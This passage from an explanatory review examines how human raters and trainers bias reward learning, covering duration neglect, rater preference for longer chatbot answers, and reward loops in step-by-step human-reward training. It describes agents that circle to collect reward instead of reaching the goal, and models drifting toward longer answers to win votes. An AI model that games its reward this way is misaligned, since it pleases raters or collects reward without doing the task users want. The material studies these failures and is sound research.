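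When people look back on an experience, they tend to give little weight to how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. According to the related peak-end rule, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment. A simple version averages the two, so if a patient's pain peaks at 8 out of 10 and falls to 2 by the end, the remembered pain is 5, whether the procedure took ten minutes or an hour.

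In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water was one degree warmer. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter trial and more.

Ariely and Loewenstein point out that this choice doesn't prove that people ignored duration. Suppose a person rates three moments of pain at 2, 5 and 8, and judges the whole by the sum of the ratings plus the change between the last two. The total is 15 plus 3, or 18. If a fourth moment follows at 4, the sum rises to 19, but the pain falls by 4 at the end, so the total is 15. This person counts every moment and still prefers the longer sequence, because the pain eases at the end.

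Other experiments did find an effect of duration. Schreiber and Kahneman found that people rated unpleasant sounds as worse when they lasted longer, but the extra time seemed to add about the same annoyance whether the sound was loud or soft. If people were adding up every moment, extra time should add more annoyance when the sound is loud. Rinot and Zakay found that people gave duration more weight in their overall rating when they also had to estimate how long each sound lasted.

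### How the question changes the weight of duration

People who care about duration may still leave it out of a rating. Ariely and Loewenstein give the example of a colleague who asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, probably to learn whether the canyon is worth visiting. If you called an ordinary trip wonderful because it lasted two weeks, you would mislead a colleague who planned to spend only a day there. A rating without duration is more useful because the colleague can decide how long to stay.

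A duration can also be hard to judge without something to compare it to, as Yeung and Soman's students found with the fitness programme. Ariely and Loewenstein therefore expected people to pay more attention to duration when they had to make a decision or had a standard for comparison. They ran four experiments with the same 27 annoying sounds, which lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some kept a constant volume, and others grew louder, quieter, or both in turn.

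One group of students rated how annoying each sound was from 0 to 100. A second group named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. A third rated it against a standard sound they had learned beforehand, and a fourth chose whether to hear the new sound again or the standard. The table shows how strongly each feature of the sounds influenced the responses. A figure of 0.3 means the response rose by 0.3 standard deviations when the feature rose by one standard deviation and the other two features were held fixed.

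| Response | Loudest moment | Last moment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one sound at a time | 0.437 | 0.394 | 0.122 |
| Payment demanded to hear it again | 0.416 | 0.206 | 0.334 |
| Rating against a standard sound | 0.494 | 0.299 | 0.266 |
| Choice between it and a standard sound | 0.357 | 0.345 | 0.304 |

Duration counted for more than twice as much when people set a price, compared the sound with a standard or made a choice. The first and last groups came from the same university, so a difference between student populations is unlikely to explain the gap. The figures depend on the sounds the researchers chose, since a wider range of durations would have made duration look more important. Hearing 27 similar sounds in a row may also have drawn attention to the few differences between them.

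In all four experiments, people also disliked sounds that got louder at the end more than sounds that got quieter, even when the average volume was the same. This preference hardly depended on how people responded, though setting a price weakened it a little.

### Undergoing something and watching it

Duration neglect may tell us little about how people judge an agent's skill. Colonoscopy patients rate something that happened to them, and the people who watched Fredrickson and Kahneman's films rated how pleasant the viewing had been. A rater who watches a simulated robot is judging its performance, and a longer episode affects the rater only by taking more time to watch.

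Yeung and Soman similarly distinguish between waiting in a bank queue and talking to the bank manager. The time in the queue is itself the drawback, while the time with the manager is a possible sign of how much help the customer got. A long chatbot answer takes time to read, like the queue, but its length may also suggest more help, like the consultation. A rater who skims spends less time on the answer but can still see how long it is, so skimming could make raters more likely to prefer the longer answer.

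People who pay attention to duration may prefer either the longer or the shorter option, depending on what they think the extra time brings. Ariely and Loewenstein's students paid more attention to duration when they compared sounds, and this made them dislike the long sounds more. But the fitness students who paid attention to duration favoured the long programme.

### Predictions for answers, clips and live reward

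Rating two answers side by side resembles the comparison experiments, because each answer gives the rater a standard for judging the other's length. She may not know whether 300 words is a lot for a question about chest pain, but she can see that the other answer has 80. Length should therefore influence her more than if she scored the answers on different days. If she also assumes that a longer answer is more helpful, she will probably lean towards it, especially when she can't check the content or is in a hurry. How much real raters do this has to be measured.

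A hurried rater might notice which answer is longer but not by how much. In *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, Schley, De Langhe and Long argue that people can easily rank amounts when thinking quickly and with little effort, but that judging the size of a gap takes more work. They studied products, such as tablet computers with different amounts of storage, not text. If the same holds for answers, an extra 50 words might help an answer about as much as an extra 200. A reward model that learned from such raters' choices but added a fixed amount for every word would then overstate the benefit of very long answers.

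The locksmith studies suggest a simple experiment. Some raters could judge how efficiently each answer deals with the question before choosing the better one, while others only choose. If length affects raters as duration affected the locksmith's customers, the first group should favour longer answers less, or even prefer shorter ones. If longer answers win because they contain more of what the user needs, judging efficiency first should make less difference.

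When clips are the same length, neither the duration heuristic nor duration neglect can affect a rater's choice through total length, but how the clips end could still matter. A rater who follows the peak-end rule would prefer a robot that stumbles and recovers to one that walks well and then stumbles, even if both clips have the same total reward. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that timing within a clip doesn't matter would then be wrong for her. She might have a good reason for her preference, since a robot that is stumbling when the clip stops may be about to fall. The peak-end rule is less certain to apply to one- or two-second clips than to longer experiences, because the middle has little time to fade from memory.

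The experiments with sounds suggest that raters would pay attention to duration if they instead watched whole episodes of unequal length. If the episodes showed robots in a maze, the raters' choice could then depend on the question. A rater asked which robot solved the maze better would probably think about speed, while one asked which robot did more might choose the slower robot.

When trainers give reward live, they don't have to judge the whole run, and the algorithm adds up their rewards. Research on duration neglect suggests that a trainer's own judgment of the whole run might differ from that total.

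In the earlier example with a reward of 0.1 per step, the 300-step run returned 30 and the 19-step run returned 11.9, including a bonus of 10 at the end. If a trainer judged the same two runs afterwards by the average of their best and last moments, the short run would score 10.1 and the long one 0.1. A program that adds up the rewards can therefore rank the long run higher even when a person looking back would prefer the short one. Researchers could check how often this happens by also asking trainers to rate each finished run and comparing those ratings with the sums.

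## How often people prefer longer answers, and why

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it blamed the chatbot's wordiness partly on its trainers, who it said preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. The announcement gave no figures. Later data support the claim that raters prefer longer answers, though the size of the preference varies a lot between datasets. It is much harder to test whether raters prefer these answers because they look more comprehensive.

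### From a slight lean to three votes in four

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured text lengths in a dataset of human choices that Anthropic published in 2022, which contains 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. The chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. The chosen text was 2.87 words longer on average, and in most pairs the two texts differed very little in length.

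These averages probably cover whole conversations, because the samples that Oprea and Bâra print include the earlier turns, which are the same for both answers. The shared text doesn't change the 16-character gap, but it makes the gap a smaller percentage of the average length than it would be for the final answers alone.

An average gap also doesn't show how often the longer answer won. If the two answers in every pair differed by 160 characters, the longer one would have to win 55% of the time for the preferred answers to be 16 characters longer on average. If they differed by only 32 characters, it would have to win 75% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the human comparisons in the WebGPT dataset. The rate here could be similar, but the averages aren't enough to confirm that.

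Oprea and Bâra also trained programs to predict the human choices. Their best program predicted about 72% of them correctly from the text alone, and about 75% when it was also given each answer's length. A toxicity score helped more, raising the figure to 78%.

The preference for longer answers is much stronger in MultiPref, a newer collection that *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analysed. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers and votes from 227 people. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair. Ties made up 26% of the votes, and excluding them leaves 30,847 judgments. In 58.7% of these judgments, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer answer won 73% of them. Counting each tie as half a vote would lower that to about 67%, if ties were as common among these pairs as in the whole collection.

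They repeated the calculation with cut-offs of 1.25, 2 and 3 times as many words. Subtracting each group of pairs from the next larger one gives approximate rates for separate bands:

| Words in the longer answer, relative to the shorter | Share of judgments | Longer answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 14% | 65% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 19% | 71% |
| 2 to 3 times | 19% | 74% |
| 3 times or more | 21% | 74% |

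The preference for longer answers grows with the difference in length and then levels off. This may partly explain why Anthropic's older data show such a small gap, since most of those pairs were close in length.

### Voters who asked the question themselves

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a question and vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Unlike hired raters, these voters asked the question themselves. *Does Style Matter?*, a 2024 analysis by the team behind the site, fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot and extra terms for the length and formatting of the answers.

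The coefficient for length was about 0.25 per standard deviation of the relative difference in length. If two chatbots are equally good and format their answers similarly, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other should therefore win about 56% of the time. Headings, lists and bold text each had a coefficient below 0.05. Careless hired raters can't be the whole explanation, because people who had a reason to care about the answer still tended to prefer the longer one.

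The Arena analysis controls for which chatbot wrote each answer. If better chatbots also write longer answers, MultiPref's 73% partly reflects their better overall quality, while the Arena coefficient mostly excludes it. But when a chatbot's answer is longer than usual because it contains more useful information, the Arena coefficient still counts the benefit of that information as an effect of length.

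### When clinicians choose

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, found that the medical answers clinicians preferred were systematically longer than the ones they rejected. Clinicians can check a medical answer better than most people can, so they should have less need to judge it by its length. The study covered 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries, who compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written which.

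The clinicians' own scores suggest that they rarely preferred the more dangerous answer, although the paper's title could be read to mean that they often did. Among 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness scores for both answers, the preferred answer scored higher in 54%, the same in 42% and lower in 4%. When the scores differed, the clinician therefore preferred the less harmful answer about 93% of the time. The equivalent figure for accuracy is about 97%. These figures may be too high because the same person gave the vote and the scores, and a clinician who liked an answer overall may have scored it generously on everything.

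Something else must have decided the 42% of choices where the harmlessness scores were equal. Elhassan and colleagues tested how well different features predicted the votes in 5,168 comparisons. They measured this with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect.

| Features used to predict the vote | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 |
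| Length, and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Whether the answer refused or referred the patient onwards | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The first two figures add up to far more than 0.731, so the two groups of features largely predict the same votes. Adding length, clarity and completeness to the safety scores improves the fit by about 0.18, and adding the safety scores to those three features improves it by about 0.14.

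Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features. Completeness doesn't fit that label well, because an answer about chest pain can do harm if it omits the warning signs that should send someone to hospital. Since the analysis groups length with completeness, it doesn't show how much length matters by itself. A more direct test would count how often the longer answer wins in pairs whose answers score equally for accuracy, harmlessness and completeness.

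Clinicians preferred longer answers, but they also gave negative harmlessness scores to 49.7% of long answers and only 22.6% of short ones. These rates compare answers to different cases, and a hard case may produce both a longer answer and more mistakes. Answers to long case descriptions got negative harmlessness scores 36.9% of the time, against 22.0% for short descriptions. The longer of two answers to the same case could therefore usually be better, even though long answers as a group contain more errors.

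The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first in the clinicians' preferences and failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, while the second-ranked model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so differences between the cases may explain some of that gap.

### Why more votes don't reveal the reason

A vote for the longer answer doesn't show whether the rater liked its length or its content. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise by defining a feature such as length as spurious if true quality, on average, doesn't depend on it once the question and all the other measured features are the same.

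Whether length counts as spurious depends on what else the researchers measured and which answers they sampled. If they recorded only length and politeness, length will probably look relevant to quality because it stands in for completeness, but it might no longer matter if they also recorded completeness. The sample matters because padding weakens the link between length and content.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this, because several different scoring rules can explain the same choices equally well. Ferrara and colleagues prove a version of this for raters who may each have their own lean. They extend the Bradley-Terry formula by one term:

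P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B) + b_k·(L(A) − L(B)))))

R is the quality of an answer, as before. L is 1 for an answer that is much longer than the other answer and 0 otherwise, and b_k is how strongly rater k favors the longer answer. If b_k is 1 and one of two equally good answers is much longer, the rater picks the longer one 73% of the time.

Suppose that one rater picks the longer answer in 73% of such pairs and another picks it in 50%, and that long answers are all better than short ones by the same amount, which may be zero. All three rows below predict exactly these votes:

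| How much better long answers are | First rater's lean | Second rater's lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, long answers are no better and the first rater is biased towards them. In the last row, long answers really are better, the first rater judges them fairly, and the second is biased against them. Even with a million more votes from these two people, we couldn't tell which of the three possibilities is true, but we can tell from their votes that the first rater's bias towards long answers is 1 greater than the second's.

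Researchers need outside information to separate quality from bias. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using some votes from people already known to be unbiased, which would fix the zero point of the scale. It isn't obvious how to find people who are unbiased about length, because anyone choosing them would need to know how much length should count.

### How much raters differ from one another

Since votes do reveal the differences between raters, Ferrara and colleagues can estimate each person's lean relative to the rest. They do this in a training method called Bias-Adjusted Direct Preference Optimization. Ordinary Direct Preference Optimization trains a chatbot on people's choices without fitting a separate reward model, and treats every choice as evidence of quality. The adjusted version learns the raters' leans during training to avoid passing them on to the chatbot.

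The method recovered individual leans well in a simulation. Sixty simulated raters chose between answers signed with different first names, and each had a built-in preference for some kinds of name over others. The estimated leans correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for names typical of women or men, and at 0.98 for names typical of Black or white Americans. On names' racial association, 20 of the 60 raters mostly leaned the opposite way from the others. For pairs that differed in this respect, the method correctly predicted 75% of new votes using individual leans, the same as with the true values, compared with 65% using a single lean for everybody.

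This is good evidence that the method can tell raters apart, but those raters were programs that followed the method's own formula, and they were choosing between names. Ferrara and colleagues don't report how widely the 227 real people in MultiPref differ in their preference for length.

A simple count of each person's votes could overstate how much people differ in their preference for longer answers. The average person in MultiPref gave about 136 judgments, of which about 80 compared answers of very different lengths. Even if everyone had the same 73% chance of picking the longer answer, most people's observed rates would range from about 63% to 83% by chance. If someone happened to pick the longer answer every time, the formula would give an infinite estimate of their preference for length unless the researchers restricted the estimate.

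Some indirect evidence suggests that the preference is widespread. Ferrara and colleagues trained chatbots with methods that give some raters' votes much more weight than others', and the chatbots still wrote answers about as long as before. If a small group were responsible for most of the preference, reweighting would probably have changed the length more. This isn't conclusive, because those methods weight raters by how well the chatbot predicts their votes, not by how much they like long answers.

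The method also estimates the preference for longer answers that all raters share, but this estimate isn't a measurement of human bias. By default, Ferrara and colleagues treat the shared preference as bias and measure it relative to the starting point of the chatbot they are training. With the same human votes, the estimate ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, depending on the chatbot and the version of the method. At those values, raters would choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% to 69% of the time.

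### Lengthening an answer on purpose

An experiment can isolate the effect of length by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to be wordier. Since a rewrite can also change the tone or fix small errors, GPT-4o then rewrote the wordy version to undo the lengthening, so that both answers in the comparison were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

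They made similar sets of 100 pairs for each of four other features (lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness). Across all five features, the average correlation with the exaggerated feature was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for a reward model. The automatic judges picked the wordier answer about 60% of the time. Language models used as judges differed most from the human majority on length and vagueness.

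The human average of −0.12 includes people's reactions to flattery and jargon as well as length, so it doesn't show how they felt about length alone. But it suggests that people aren't easily won over by exaggerated style when a plainer version of the same answer is next to it. A model judge's preference for length is therefore poor evidence of what people prefer.

The short and long versions also differed slightly in content. One short answer says in 10 words that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The 41-word version adds jogging, cycling and a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day, but it also talks about "muscular fortification" and cortisol. A rater may prefer it for the extra facts or reject it for the stilted wording.

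A hundred pairs are also too few to detect a small preference. If people had no preference, they would usually choose the longer answer in between 40% and 60% of the pairs by chance. It would take nearly 800 pairs to reliably distinguish a true rate of 55% from 50%. The experiment could have detected a preference as strong as the 73% in MultiPref, but it could easily have missed one like WebGPT's.

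People may be less impressed by padding when they see the short and padded versions of an answer together. When Steyvers and colleagues showed people one explanation at a time, longer explanations made them more confident that the answer was right. But a rater who sees a 10-word answer beside a 41-word version of it can tell how little the extra words add. In ordinary comparisons, the two answers usually make different points, so padding is harder to spot.

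### How the explanations fit the evidence

People probably prefer longer answers in good part because they contain more information. Hu and colleagues measured the information in answers and found that each extra paragraph tends to add less that is new. That would explain why the rate at which people prefer the longer answer in MultiPref stops rising once it is about twice as long as the other. The clinicians' votes also fit this explanation, since they agreed closely with their scores for accuracy and harmlessness. But the rate would level off in much the same way if raters noticed which answer was longer and paid little attention to how much longer.

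The experiment on wordiness does not rule out that people prefer longer answers because they look thorough, since an answer can look thorough without being wordy. In MultiPref, answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, won about 73% of the comparisons with unformatted ones, the same rate as for long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters also seem to have liked lists. Reward models strongly favoured the answers that GPT-4o had turned into lists, and their choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of those pairs. GPT-4o was meant to leave the content unchanged, so this preference is less likely to come from extra facts. It may not be a mistake, though, since a list can make the same facts easier to find.

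If raters fall back on length because they can't check the content, experts should rely on it less. The clinicians still preferred longer answers, but no one without medical training judged the same pairs, so the size of any difference between experts and non-experts is unknown. Checking was hard even for clinicians, who agreed with one another less about accuracy than about fairness or confidence. The models they preferred tended to be more accurate when answers were short (a correlation of 0.62), but not when answers were long (0.01). Errors may be harder to notice in a long answer, but these correlations rest on at most 13 models, and the long answers may have dealt with harder cases.

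None of the studies gave some raters less time than others, so the effect of time pressure is untested. Comparing fast raters with slow ones would be weak evidence, because people who work quickly may differ in other ways. A proper test would randomly give some raters a short deadline and see whether they chose longer answers more often.

The instructions that raters receive could also affect their preference for longer answers. For its older data, Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks with different instructions. A longer answer can easily be more helpful, but a short reply may be safer when someone asks for something harmful. Oprea and Bâra's average gap of 16 characters combines both kinds of comparison, so it could partly hide a stronger preference for length in the helpfulness data.

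### When people choose the shorter answer

In one pair that Oprea and Bâra print, a user wants pranks to play with a pen. The preferred reply, at 22 words, only insists that the earlier suggestions involved pens, while the rejected one, at 43 words, describes a prank that ends with unzipping someone's clothes. In another pair, a user says that getting drunk makes him feel better. The preferred reply has 50 words and suggests deep breathing or mindfulness instead of alcohol. The rejected one has 20 words, and in it the assistant first says it is glad that he enjoys drinking. Content explains both choices more convincingly than length does.

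Shorter answers also won often in MultiPref. They received 27% of the decided votes (about 4,900) when the other answer was at least 1.5 times as long, and about a quarter when it was at least three times as long. Some of these questions may have needed only a brief reply, like the one about an offensive tweet in Hu and colleagues' study. In other cases, the longer answer may have contained a mistake, or the rater may have preferred to read less.

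## How step-by-step human reward favours longer episodes

Trainers who reward an agent move by move don't have to judge how long an episode should be. Knox and Stone, however, asked the trainers in their maze experiment to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible, and promised 25% more pay to the half whose robots later did this best. Most trainers still gave rewards under which a robot that weighted all future reward equally would never have reached the water.

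### How TAMER turns key presses into behaviour

Knox and Stone's experiments build on TAMER, a method they introduced in 2009 for training an agent from human feedback alone. As in the maze described earlier, TAMER spreads each key press over the agent's last few moves and fits a model of the trainer's reward. R(s, a) is the reward the model predicts for action a in situation s. In the maze, a step with no key press counts as a neutral reward of 0.

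The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It ignores any reward that might follow, so basic TAMER has a discount factor of 0. This makes learning easy, but the trainer has to teach the right action in every place, because the agent can't work out a route for itself.

VI-TAMER, which Knox and Stone built for the maze, learns R in the same way but also plans ahead. It gives each place a value V:

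V(s) = the highest value of R(s, a) + γ·V(s′) over all actions a

Here s′ is the cell the action leads to, and γ is the discount factor. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the goal's value is 0. The program updates the values of all 30 cells about 40 times during each step, so the robot soon behaves almost optimally under the current reward model. If it still avoids the goal, the cause must be the reward model or the way the program adds up future rewards, not poor planning.

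### Trainers give more reward than punishment

Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a simulated cooking task. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 subjects gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agents generally performed worst. Over all of training, 69.8% of the feedback was positive.

Knox and Stone then checked two of their own datasets, from 27 people who had trained agents to play Tetris and 19 who had trained the car that rocks between two hills. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more positive than negative reward.

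### Why circling can pay more than arriving

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, used a task small enough to work through by hand. A virtual dog has to cross a three-by-three grid of tiles to reach a house in the top right corner. A path runs up the left side and along the top to the house, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of.

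Suppose the owner gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one, and leaving the garden for the path counts as correct. From the tile halfway up the left side, the dog can walk up, right and right again into the house, which earns 3. It can also walk up, right, down into the garden and left, back to where it began. This lap has three correct steps and one wrong one, so it earns 2, and the dog can repeat it.

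With a discount factor of 1, two laps already earn more than going home. Even a huge bonus for entering the house wouldn't make stopping the better choice, because the dog could always earn more by doing another lap before collecting the bonus. The lap is a positive circuit, a problem that Knox and Stone first linked to human reward in 2012.

With a discount factor below 1, circling has a finite value. If a loop earns r per step on average, going round it forever is worth about

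r / (1 − γ)

The dog's loop gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, the same as in Knox and Stone's example. With γ at 0.99, the loop's discounted return is about 50. The table gives the exact values for the dog when it starts from the tile halfway up the left side.

| Discount factor | Walk straight into the house | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 50.3 |
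| 1 | 3 | no limit |

In Knox and Stone's maze, a trainer would have to press the reward key about 50 times during the 0.8 seconds of the robot's last step to make reaching the goal more attractive than a loop worth 50 units of reward.

The dog's owner in this example rewards only correct steps and punishes wrong ones just as strongly, so the circling doesn't come from a preference for long walks or from overly generous praise. Circling earns a net reward because a single wrong step returns the dog to where it can take three correct ones. If trainers also reward more generously than they punish, more loops earn a net reward.

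### What happened with the car and in the maze

Knox and Stone varied the discount factor for the car. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 trainers' reward models led to the worst possible performance, where the car failed to reach the hilltop within 400 steps. With 0.99, 18 of the 19 models did the same. The cars trained with a discount factor of 1 often did well at first and got much worse later, so they hadn't simply failed to find the hilltop.

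These trainers had taught cars that looked only one action ahead, and they might have rewarded a car that planned further ahead differently. So in the maze experiment, Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to robots with different discount factors. A session ended after the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Knox and Stone show the success rates in a chart, and the counts in the table are those that reproduce the p-values of their tests. They report no such test for the discount factor of 0.99.

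| Discount factor | Trainers | Robots that reached the goal all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 7 | no test reported |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

The groups are small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The differences between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03) and between 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) are harder to attribute to chance.

Since the maze has only 30 cells, Knox and Stone could also search each trainer's reward model for positive circuits, which are loops that give the agent a net gain in reward each time it completes them. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83%. The seven trainers whose models had none had all given much more punishment than reward, so every trainer who gave mostly reward had created a positive circuit.

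### Trainers change their feedback when the robot circles

Trainers leaned towards reward only in some groups. All ten trainers gave mainly positive reward when the discount factor was 0, and five of eight did when it was 0.7. At 0.99 and 1, most gave mainly negative reward. Because Knox and Stone assigned the discount factors at random, the robots' behaviour probably caused much of this difference. Some trainers may have chosen punishment as a strategy, and others may have seen more bad moves. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

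More punishment can stop circling from earning a net reward, but half of the trainers who gave mainly punishment still left at least one loop in the maze that earned one. In each group, the robots that never reached the goal had received more reward relative to punishment than any of the robots that did reach it, the opposite of what a teacher would normally expect.

Knox and Stone reject making all feedback negative to hurry agents to the end of an episode, because this assumes that every ending is a success. They tested a maze with a black pit closer to the start than the water. If the trainer only punishes, the agent's quickest way to end the punishment is to enter the pit. This is called termination bias, the reverse of survival bias, which can also arise when agents imitate demonstrations.

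### Letting the rewards continue after the goal

Another remedy is to have the agent plan as if the task never ended. In Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, the goal leads straight back to the start, so reaching it no longer cuts the agent off from future reward.

The effect is easiest to see when a positive constant c is added to the reward of every step. In a task that never ends, this adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. If episodes can end, the constant adds more to the value of long episodes than short ones.

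In the continuing version, the dog still earns reward by circling in the garden, but it now earns more by taking the proper route. If it starts again from the bottom left each time it enters the house and takes only correct steps, it earns 1 per step forever. With γ at 0.99, this gives a discounted return of 100, compared with about 50 for circling.

The change worked well for robots in the maze. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the goal all five times, and at 0.9, 14 of 20 did. At a discount factor of 1, which makes little sense in a task without an end, 12 of 23 did. Performance was similar at all discount factors below 1. At 0.9 and below, the more successful robots now also tended to have received more positive reward, as one would expect from ordinary teaching.

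A continuing task makes loops harmless only if the proper route earns more reward per step than the best loop. If an owner praised her dog for any step on the path, in either direction, the dog would earn as much praise by pacing up and down as by going home.

### Why researchers don't simply stop agents from looking ahead

A discount factor of 0 avoids the problem, and all the earlier projects that Knox and Stone reviewed had discounted future reward more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning. But an agent that looks ahead can learn where the goal is as well as which step to take next. Knox and Stone tested this by taking robots that had succeeded in the continuing maze and starting each one from ten different cells off the best route. Of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the goal from all ten.

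They then blocked the best route just before the goal. Nine of those 19 robots found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. This second test is closer to what a trainer needs in practice, because it measures whether the robot can still reach the goal when the steps she taught no longer work. Robots with different discount factors may also have explored different parts of the maze during training, so planning might not account for the whole difference in the first test.

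The continuing version succeeded in a maze small enough for the program to update every cell all the time. For larger tasks, programs usually update mostly the places near the agent. When Knox and Stone used a planner that works this way in the continuing maze, the robots took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the ordinary version.

Positive reward seems to have caused trouble here too, in a different way. All places start with a value of 0, and those near the robot soon gain value from the trainer's rewards. Unvisited places further away stay at 0, so the robot turns back to places it has already visited, and the trainer never gets a chance to reward the steps near the goal. The robot can therefore linger even when it would lose no reward by reaching the goal.

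With the same planner, some robots completed a run by the shortest route and then went back to worse behaviour. This happened to seven of nine robots when the goal ended the episode and to four of 11 in the continuing version, a difference that is suggestive at best (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suspect that trainers praised a robot more after it had done well, which could have increased the reward from looping when episodes ended at the goal.

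### The maze with a pit

When Knox and Stone added the pit, they kept the discount factor at 0.99. In the continuing version, reaching either the goal or the pit returned the program to the start. The ordinary planner again did much better in the continuing version than in the version with endings (p < 0.0001 for reaching the goal ten times). The continuing task therefore helped even when some endings were failures, and the program did not need information about which endings were good.

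Among robots whose episodes ended, those with the weaker planner reached the goal more often than those with the stronger one. Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planner was worse at finding the loops that earned reward. If so, better planning made the robots worse at the task by making them better at collecting reward. Improving an agent's planning won't fix a reward that favours staying away from the goal.

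The pit also made training easier in some ways. A robot that fell into it learned about the nearby cells, and some of those cells lay on the way to the goal. Knox and Stone are therefore cautious about comparing success rates in mazes with and without a pit.

### Reward as a comment on an action

People's rewards would make more sense as a way to tell the agent "that was right" than as compensation for its work. For example, an owner who gives her dog a biscuit at every correct turn could expect it to learn the way home, and she might not realise that it could get more biscuits by walking in circles.

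Ho and colleagues tested this idea in the yard with the garden. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reports further analysis of the same responses and adds new experiments. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs each take one step. Their responses could range from a mild shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1). The 24 steps covered every possible move, so the researchers could calculate what a dog would earn on any route.

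Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that made at least one loop worthwhile. The researchers judged this by each person's own view of what a dog would accept. For example, 35 people thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. People who made a loop worthwhile could therefore have recognised this by thinking about the whole loop.

The participants' average response across all moves was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, so they didn't lean towards reward overall. Yet a longer, six-step loop through two garden tiles earned an average of 1.20. This supports the worked example's point that even balanced feedback can create positive circuits.

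Two patterns of feedback were common. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, much as the owner in the worked example does. Another 16 rewarded any step that kept the dog on the path, even one that took it away from the house. Most of this second group had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they probably hadn't misunderstood the aim. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first and to find the house later. Their feedback allows the simplest loop, in which a dog could earn rewards by walking back and forth between two path tiles.

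A learner that treats feedback as a comment can handle such loops well. Ho and colleagues describe one that starts with a set of possible routes and calculates how likely the trainer's feedback would be if each route were the intended one. Suppose that trainers praise correct steps nine times as often as wrong ones, and that the learner starts with even odds that a step is right. One praise raises the odds to 9 to 1, and a second raises them to 81 to 1. Further praise makes the learner more certain but gives it no reason to return for more praise.

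Basic TAMER behaves much like this learner, because its discount factor is 0 and so a reward affects only the choice of the action that earned it. Ho and colleagues show that the two ways of reading feedback lead to the same actions unless the learner adds future rewards to the immediate one.

### Do trainers notice the loop?

In the first experiment, every dog took a single step, so nobody saw a dog walk in circles. A careless trainer could also create loops without thinking of reward as a message. So in a second experiment, 37 people trained what they believed was one dog for eight days. Ho and colleagues had programmed the dog in advance to learn the route by the sixth day and walk the six-step loop on the last. By then people gave smaller rewards for correct steps, but 24 of the 37 still gave more reward than punishment over the whole loop.

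In a longer version, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before the loop. The average reward for the whole loop fell to 0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. Correct steps along the path still earned clearly positive feedback, about 0.43 per step, so other loops may still have earned a positive total reward. People seem to reduce their rewards as a learner improves, but only slowly. A designer could remove the loop at once by rewarding only entry into the house.

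Ho and colleagues also had people train live learning programs, some of which maximised reward while others treated it as a signal. They conclude from all three sets of experiments that people are strongly biased towards using reward to communicate. The loops are strong evidence that people don't plan their feedback for a reward-maximising learner, but weaker evidence for what people have in mind instead, since neither of the two original theories predicted that so many people would reward every step on the path.

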